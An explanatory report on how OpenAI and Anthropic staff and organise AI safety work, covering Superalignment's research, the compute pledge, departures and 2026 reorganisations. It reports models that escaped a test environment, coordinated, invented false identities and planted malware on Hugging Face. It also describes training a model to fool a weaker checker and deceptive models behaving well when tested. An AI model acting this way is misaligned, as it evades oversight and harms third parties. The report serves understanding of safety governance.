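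The split makes OpenAI's alignment staff hard to count. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that OpenAI probably had more than 100 people working on alignment if all work on RLHF was included, up from three to five two years earlier. By that count, Superalignment had at most about a fifth of the alignment staff, and most of the others were improving the training of current models. If product work were excluded, nearly all of the alignment staff would be in Superalignment.

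### How the agenda divided

OpenAI's announcement set out three stages for aligning the automated researcher: training, validation and adversarial testing of the whole process. The first stage consisted of training methods, including scalable oversight and research on how models generalise to tasks that nobody has supervised. Validation combined an automated search for bad behaviour, which is a form of evaluation, with automated interpretability. For adversarial testing, also a form of evaluation, the team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst of them.

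Leike wanted to keep the methods for training a model separate from the methods for checking it. If researchers train a model against the same test they use to judge it, the model may learn to pass the test without becoming any safer. Interpretability's role at OpenAI was therefore to check models in a way that training hadn't already influenced.

#### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), was about training. People didn't yet have to supervise AI smarter than they are, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied the problem by substituting a small model for the people and a large model for the superhuman AI.

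The experiment had three steps. The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the "performance gap recovered":

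(large model's score with flawed labels − small model's score) ÷ (large model's score with correct labels − small model's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's flawed labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A result of zero would mean it did no better than the small model.

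The team ran the test on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The team also tried adding a term to the training that rewarded the large model for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

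The other two tasks went less well. In chess, the large model recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, although results improved when each model supervised a slightly larger one in stages. On the ChatGPT data, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that recovery was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. This task was the closest to how companies align their models, so the poor result matters more than its coverage suggests. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they didn't recommend using their methods in products.

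The researchers also pointed out two ways in which their set-up might be too easy. The large models had already been trained on human writing that included examples of work at the level the test was trying to draw out, but nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work. Future models may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post published with the paper, announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on aligning superhuman AI.

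#### Interpretability by machine

OpenAI's alignment researchers had begun automating interpretability before Superalignment existed. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe what activated each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, but most of the descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The method also needed a lot of computing power and worked less well on larger models.

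By 2024 the team had turned to sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. Earlier researchers had penalised activity to make their autoencoders use few features, but this also distorted the features' values. Gao and colleagues instead kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each piece of text and set the rest to zero. They also reduced the number of "dead" features, which never respond to anything. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their experiments went dead, but only 7% did in the largest autoencoder.

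To find out how much the autoencoder missed, the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Many features had no clear meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the plain-language account of the work, estimated that a full map of such a model might need billions or trillions of features. A method like this could easily have used a large share of the promised chips.

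#### Adversarial testing

Superalignment published much less on adversarial testing. Of the four main papers that credit the team or one of its groups, none is mainly about catching deliberately misaligned models, though two use a similar idea on a small scale. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the scalable oversight group had people insert errors into computer code, then compared how many AI critics and paid human reviewers found. The AI critics caught substantially more, and people preferred their critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

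The second paper comes closer to the original plan. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of llm outputs*, trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems while a much weaker model checked its answers. In some rounds, they rewarded the strong model for wrong solutions that fooled the checker, then trained the checker on those solutions so that the same trick wouldn't work again. They stopped once the strong model could no longer fool it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the reason for the work, which is that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. Training against the checker kept the solutions easy to check but gave up about half of the accuracy gain, and the researchers tried it on only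 one dataset.

The weak-to-strong and prover-verifier papers are both about better training, so judging by published output, Superalignment was mainly a training-methods team with a substantial interpretability group. Those two papers and the autoencoder paper have 20 different authors between them. Fifteen worked on at least one of the training papers and nine on the autoencoder paper, including four people who did both kinds of work. Author lists are only a rough guide to how the team divided its staff, and they miss any unpublished testing. They also don't show much about evaluation elsewhere in the company. Leike told AXRP that OpenAI's governance team was working on how to test for dangerous capabilities.

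### What the 20% could mean

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune in May 2024, days after the team closed, draws on about six people familiar with Superalignment. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune.

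One of the sources said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. It might also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year.

These readings differ widely. In the table below, 100 units stand for a year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company's total is assumed to double every year, purely for illustration.

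| Year | OpenAI's total | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 1% for three years, then 17% | 20% of the growing total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 160 |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 300 |

If alignment research got 20% of the July 2023 compute each year, it would receive four times as much as at 5% a year. A fifth of OpenAI's growing total would be 15 times as much as the 5% reading, but OpenAI never promised that. It pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which Leike said at the time included the chips OpenAI could already use and those it had ordered. Even on the most generous reading of the pledge, alignment research's share would fall to 2.5% of the company's total compute by the fourth year in this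 example.

The vagueness also makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If the company promised 20% every year, it plainly failed. If it meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI didn't honor the reservation, because a team with chips set aside shouldn't have had to keep asking for more while it was so far below its share.

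Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike supported the central complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

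OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune and didn't immediately respond to Quartz. That summer, five senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over several years, NDTV reported. Kwon's letter also said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman made the same point in a post on 1 August 2024, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces.

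OpenAI has a fair point that the computing power wasn't reserved for the Superalignment team. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another group might use much of it to scale up what Superalignment invented. But OpenAI also widened the purpose. In 2023 it promised the 20% to aligning superintelligence and described making ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work, whereas "safety efforts across the entire company" could include both. OpenAI isn't known to have published figures that would show whether it met either version of the commitment.

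### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. He made no public complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned within days and was much more critical. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He later joined Anthropic.

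OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's count, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. Bloomberg reported that Superalignment would become part of OpenAI's broader research efforts. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Superalignment's main papers were all experimental, so "theory" describes its work poorly, but Altman and Brockman did seem to want safety research closer to the next product.

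No public list shows where the 25 went. Some moved to teams that let them continue similar projects, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Pavel Izmailov, one of the lead researchers on the weak-to-strong paper, moved to work on reasoning, according to a biography that OpenAI posted for an online talk. The same page lists his colleague Collin Burns as a Superalignment researcher, so Izmailov probably moved before the team closed.

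The team's papers continued to appear after it disbanded. OpenAI published the GPT-4 autoencoders on 6 June 2024, the prover-verifier work on 17 July, and the study of AI critics that same summer. A count of papers by publication date would therefore show the team's output peaking just after its end.

### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. That August, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months.

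Kokotajlo's 30 people included staff outside Superalignment. They all worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, and he did not count staff who made current products safer. Goldman's article names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. With Sutskever and Leike, they account for ten of the roughly 14 departures, if Kokotajlo counted the two leaders among his 30.

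OpenAI lost people from both Superalignment's training research and its interpretability research. Burns, Kirchner and Burda had worked on the training papers. Bills had helped build the system for explaining neurons, and Wu had worked on that system, the autoencoders and weak-to-strong generalisation. Six people co-wrote more than one of the weak-to-strong, prover-verifier and autoencoder papers, and four of them (Sutskever, Leike, Wu and Kirchner) had left by late August.

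Kokotajlo's figures are an estimate by a former employee and public critic of OpenAI. He had left four months earlier, so for the later departures he must have relied on announcements or on friends who still worked there. He thought people had given up one by one as OpenAI turned towards products, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI's remaining safety researchers were doing more than its published work from this period shows.

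An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In the statement Goldman quoted, the spokesperson did not dispute the fall from 30 to 16 or give another count.

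## OpenAI since 2024: separate safety teams moved into research

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 but still had several groups working on the risks of its models. Over the next two years, it shut two of them and placed its remaining safety teams under a research executive. It is still disputed whether OpenAI also broke up the team that tests for catastrophic risks.

The teams did different jobs, and two of them did little or no technical research, but press accounts often present these events as one long retreat from safety.

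| Team | Main job | Size | Kind of work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | No known figure | Policy | Closed October 2024; other departments absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission and checking the company's conduct against it | Seven (press report) | Mission and communications | Closed early 2026; staff moved to other teams |
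| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | No known figure | Mainly evaluations | Lost its head in July 2026; the rest is in dispute |
| Safety Systems | Making models safe to release | No known figure | Training methods and evaluations | Moved under the head of alignment in July 2026 |

The last two rows overlap because the Safety Systems head's work also covered Preparedness evaluations. Even if headcounts were available for both, adding them could count some people twice.

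### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had similarly complained to Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what research was appropriate to publish. Both men worked on policy and governance. Frank papers on those subjects are more likely to embarrass an employer than papers about autoencoders, so these complaints may not apply equally to the technical teams.

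Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. The team helped explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public, according to Data Phoenix, which puts its size at six or seven. It was also supposed to make sure that the company's internal operations fitted that mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

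Mission Alignment tried to keep OpenAI true to its stated purpose, whereas Superalignment's researchers trained models and built tools to study them. Mission Alignment's name has caused some confusion between the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo says it seems to have been, which makes it look as though OpenAI shut down its alignment research twice. Mission Alignment's seven people would also be less than 4% of the roughly 200 safety staff in Olson's outside count from March 2026.

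The two closures therefore show almost nothing about how OpenAI divides staff among training methods, evaluations and interpretability. They did remove two groups whose job was to ask whether the company as a whole was ready or was keeping to its mission, questions that evaluators can't answer with test scores.

### Preparedness and Safety Systems before 2026

Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate OpenAI's models, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The company's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covered four risk areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By April 2025, OpenAI had found in tests that its most advanced models were close to giving non-experts meaningful help in creating biological weapons.

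The team lost two leaders in less than a year. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry, an MIT professor, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. By April 2025, Candela had also stepped down and become what he called an intern, working on healthcare applications of AI.

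An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams shared the preparedness work, each focused on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safety mitigations. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group would handle governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose leaders serve for a year, and the spokesperson said she was in charge of deciding which protections a model needed. So OpenAI had already spread out the work more than a year before anyone reported that it had disbanded the team. It still hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness.

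Safety Systems had a steadier history. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. His work covered Preparedness evaluations, model alignment and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against explicit rules. He therefore already managed some of the people who trained models to behave and some of the people who tested them.

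### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate the safety and research teams. Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, took charge of the safety teams as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. By mid-August, the company was calling Jain "our head of safety".

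Mark Chen wrote in a memo to staff that demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them in much shorter cycles. According to The Next Web, he also said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Glaese now oversees both the people who align OpenAI's models and the people who check them. Jan Leike had wanted to keep training and checking separate at Superalignment because he worried that researchers would train a model on the test itself, which a shared manager doesn't necessarily encourage. But a head of alignment has some stake in results that show her teams' training worked. Heidecke already had a similar conflict of interest, and the reorganisation moved it up a level.

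Other safety leaders left around the same time. Agarwal left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization". No published figures show whether the number of researchers under these leaders rose or fell.

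### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The news was awkward because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, one of several articles repeating the report, said the team had assessed risks and developed ways to reduce them.

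"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carried an apology for inaccurate information, and Engadget said it understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web kept its original article up under a note about the denial. It admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but said the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

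Both accounts say that senior staff each take responsibility for one area of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. Scandinaro has stepped down from running Preparedness but is still at OpenAI, where he works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Neither side claims that the work has stopped. Engadget's original text mentioned "staff cuts", but The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, so there is no good evidence that OpenAI has fewer evaluators than before.

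OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI can fairly say they do if it is enough for the same evaluators to do the same work under the same department, but not if a team needs its own manager. In its statement, OpenAI didn't name a new head of Preparedness and described three research leaders who report directly to Jain. If that is the whole structure, nobody below Jain is now responsible for all three risks, and Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

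That supports much of the Financial Times's description, though "disbanded" is probably too strong. The change was also smaller than the first headlines implied, since OpenAI's spokesperson had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work. The clearest loss in July 2026 was a full-time leader for catastrophic risk, a post Scandinaro had held for about five months.

### Separate teams or embedded ones

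Chen's case for embedding safety staff in research is mostly about timing. A final check can accomplish less when the release cycle is shorter. If evaluators discover a week before launch that a finished model is very good at breaking into computer networks, the company can do little except delay the launch or put filters around the model. Testing earlier versions during training might have given the evaluators' colleagues time to change the training itself.

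Embedding may also make people more likely to act on warnings. The Next Web noted that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, because the staff who write the assessments don't build the models. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product, because its managers are responsible for finishing models as well as finding their flaws. An evaluator who wants to stop a launch may have to persuade a manager under pressure to meet the deadline.

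Dividing the work by subject adds another problem because some risks span several subjects. In the Hugging Face attack, models that were meant to be taking a test coordinated with one another, invented false identities and planted malware. The malware would clearly concern the cybersecurity lead. Coordination among models and escape from a test environment might belong to the self-improvement lead, the staff who test alignment or whoever secures OpenAI's research computers. Each could find a manageable problem in their own area and miss how serious the combination was.

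OpenAI's structure in 2025 may have addressed this concern. Evaluators could work in separate teams while the Safety Advisory Group combined their findings. The board also had a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, which made recommendations on critical decisions and stood outside the research division. If both bodies still work that way, embedding safety staff in research reduces their independence less than the critics fear. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 didn't name the advisory group's members and Agarwal has since left. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that even staff couldn't tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

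The record so far doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. Preparedness still had its own head while the models were preparing their attack, which went on for months before anyone caught it, according to The Next Web. Having a separate team evidently didn't guarantee an early warning, though securing test environments may not have been that team's job.

OpenAI's experience in 2025, when several teams shared the work, wasn't encouraging either. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing from months to days. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing the safety report on it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the new framework overall but noted that OpenAI had dropped a promise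 to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects. Tests without that training can underestimate what a determined group could do with a model. The company's spokesperson called its practices "really rigorous" and disputed that it had reduced testing. Even if the critics were right, the cause may have been the rush to release models, which would have left a separate team with less time too.

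The better evidence for embedding comes from around the start of October 2026, when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026), OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The safety teams had by then reported to Glaese for almost three months, so a bad result could still stop a launch after they moved into research. The slowdown in early August came only days after the reported change to Preparedness, too soon to credit to the new structure.

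That is only one case, and probably an easy one. Executives have a clear reason to wait when a model fails a test, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Independence matters most when the results are ambiguous and the head of research wants to go ahead but the evaluators don't. No such disagreement has become public since the reorganisation, and OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision.

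### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next to take the care it needed. He argued that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but that this approach no longer worked for models this capable.

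Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

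Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier because launches were coming faster. Robinson thought they were coming too fast for proper care. If he was right, involving safety staff earlier would help only if someone also slowed the schedule. His comparison with nuclear plants, which have layers of backup, suggests keeping an independent check in addition to the evaluators inside research, though it doesn't settle how a company should arrange its teams.

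The dismissals became public two days before his essay, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

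On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking to The Information any concerns about monitoring the Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models closely and to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

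Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working on commitments across several companies to keep AI systems monitorable. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

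OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling rules, but gave no details.

At least in Korbak's case, both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have decided that he told METR more than company rules allowed, while he thought the investigation required it. The details of what he shared and what the rules said aren't public, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. The dismissals therefore don't prove that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns. They could still discourage staff from speaking to outside testers, since employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid the same mistake.

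### What remains at the end of 2026

The auditors' work continued. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations in a pilot that places outside assessors inside the company. METR was one of them, so the letter's worst fear had not come true about six weeks after the dismissals. The others were Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, and Goodfire and Transluce, which develop ways to study what goes on inside models. The four organisations are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring systems.

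These assessors could supply some of the independence that OpenAI's own evaluators lose by reporting through research. OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication of results. But the assessors depend on the company for access and work in a secure environment on its premises, and the protocols also set periods for responsible disclosure. Their effectiveness will depend heavily on how much staff feel free to tell them, which makes the unexplained dismissals more important.

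Training methods and evaluations are easier to locate within OpenAI than interpretability. Glaese has led alignment since before July. The catastrophic-risk evaluators worked under Jain in August, when OpenAI last described the arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds a round of testing before the one for public release. When OpenAI's own staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments). After release, it focuses on protecting against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

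OpenAI's publications from the autumn also mostly concern evaluations or safeguards. Its alignment blog features the LASER evaluation method and an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Recent entries on its *Safety* news page cover Control Room (a way to track and stop AI workloads) and new protections for teenagers.

Interpretability work is much less visible. None of those publications is mainly about it, and *Managing frontier AI risk* doesn't mention it in its headings. This doesn't show that OpenAI has given it up, because the posts cover only a few months and a research group may go a long time between papers. But Superalignment had a substantial interpretability group in 2024, and as far as is known, OpenAI hasn't said how many people do that work now. Its decision to bring in Goodfire and Transluce suggests that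 it still wants interpretability skills, either to add to its own researchers or because it has too few.

Outside help also makes the split harder to estimate. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company, and a count of its employees would leave out both these fellows and the assessors. No further reorganisation of the safety teams had become public by early December. The most detailed description OpenAI has given of who does its catastrophic-risk work is still the one that identifies Jain's three research leaders.

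## Anthropic's investment in interpretability

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its interpretability team, but it has treated the work as central since it was founded in 2021. For most of that time, nobody could use the results to improve a product or decide on a release. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved from its main project, a long-term attempt to explain fully how models work, towards research likely to help safety staff immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

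### The founding bet

Before co-founding Anthropic, Chris Olah led one of the first systematic attempts to work out the steps a neural network computes, first at Google and then at OpenAI. This field is now known as mechanistic interpretability. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic's founders made the work a central part of the company's direction and applied it to language models. Earlier research had dealt mainly with image models, in which researchers had found individual neurons (units that each output one number) that responded to cars. They had also traced how a car neuron takes signals from neurons that detect wheels in the lower part of the picture.

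The safety argument starts from the concern that a model that deceives people may also behave well when it recognises a test. Amodei compares relying on such a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. In 2021 the team gave a broader reason in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (quoted in part by the blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The researchers hoped to reverse engineer models much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a finished program. This might explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. On that view, a company has to start years before it needs the results, because the biggest benefits come with later, more dangerous models.

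Anthropic still makes a strong claim for the method when it recruits. In its job advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, it describes mechanistic understanding as "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". It doesn't compare the method with others, which is normal for a recruiting pitch. Anthropic repeats the claim in its advertisement for a *Research Manager, Interpretability* and calls the work one of its "core research bets".

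*Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) listed mechanistic interpretability as one of several favoured research directions, alongside scaling supervision and studying how AI systems learn and generalise. The company wanted its research to cover a wide range of cases, from safety being easy to achieve to its being extremely difficult. Interpretability is most valuable in the difficult cases, where a model's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later.

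Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

Interpretability research also costs little by the standards of a frontier AI company. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $315,000 to $560,000 for its interpretability scientists and engineers. For 27 people, the number of authors on the team's main 2025 paper, that would total $8.5 million to $15.1 million a year. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Shares and computing power could easily cost more than the interpretability salaries, but even four times the upper salary total would be less than 1% of a year's personnel spending at the 2026 rate. The main sacrifice is the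 time these people could spend on other safety research.

### Scientists and engineers

The scientists look for the algorithms that a model has learned. They propose an explanation of some behaviour, test it on a toy model, and then try it on a large one. Anthropic accepts a strong research record in any field but also wants some experience of interpretability. It warns applicants that the first textbook on the subject is years away. It expects everyone on the team to write code, run experiments and interpret the results, so counting scientists and engineers separately by job title would divide people whose work overlaps a good deal.

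The team needs engineers mostly because of the volume of data. To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the team runs a model over a huge amount of text and saves its internal activity. Suppose one layer of the model produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Saving that layer for 10 billion tokens takes 160 terabytes, and saving ten layers takes 1.6 petabytes. The engineers then have to shuffle all of it, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and an autoencoder learns badly from one document at a time. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job posting lists two representative projects of this sort: a pipeline that handles petabytes of activity, and spreading the training across many processors.

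A scientist who is good at forming hypotheses about neural networks may not know how to do this reliably. Anthropic asks its engineers for at least five years of experience building software, but only "some" experience of AI research.

They also build tools. One, called Garcon, lets a researcher inspect a large model from an ordinary coding notebook without first working out how the model is spread across dozens of machines. Other tools are for colleagues elsewhere in the company. The team often works with Alignment Science and Societal Impacts, and it has a joint project on model architectures with the staff who run pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Interpretability staff on that project may be changing how models are built, but a count by team would still classify their work as interpretability.

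### How many people

None of the three job adverts gives the team's headcount. They describe the team as growing fast and still hiring scientists and engineers, though not managers. They are undated, but all three cite 2025 research as the team's latest, so Anthropic must have written or updated them after that research came out. The only other evidence of the team's size is the author lists on papers.

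| Date | Evidence | People | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | None that gives a team size | Gap | |
| 2025 | Authors of the circuit tracing paper | 27 | Inference from an author list |
| 2025 | All technical safety researchers at Anthropic | 40 | Outside estimate |
| 2025 or later | Job adverts | "Fast-growing", no number | Company statement |
| May 2026 | Authors of the natural language autoencoder paper | 20 | Inference from an author list |
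| November 2026 | Team page | No number | Company statement |

The 27 names come from Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which cites the paper in full. The two papers describe different projects, so the drop to 20 names doesn't mean that the team shrank. Only five people appear on both lists, so the lists contain 42 different names in total.

Not all of the 42 belong to the team. The 2026 list includes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Jeff Wu, probably the Jeffrey Wu who did interpretability research at OpenAI until 2024. Some members of the team may be on neither list. A few dozen people is a reasonable guess for the team's size in 2025 and 2026.

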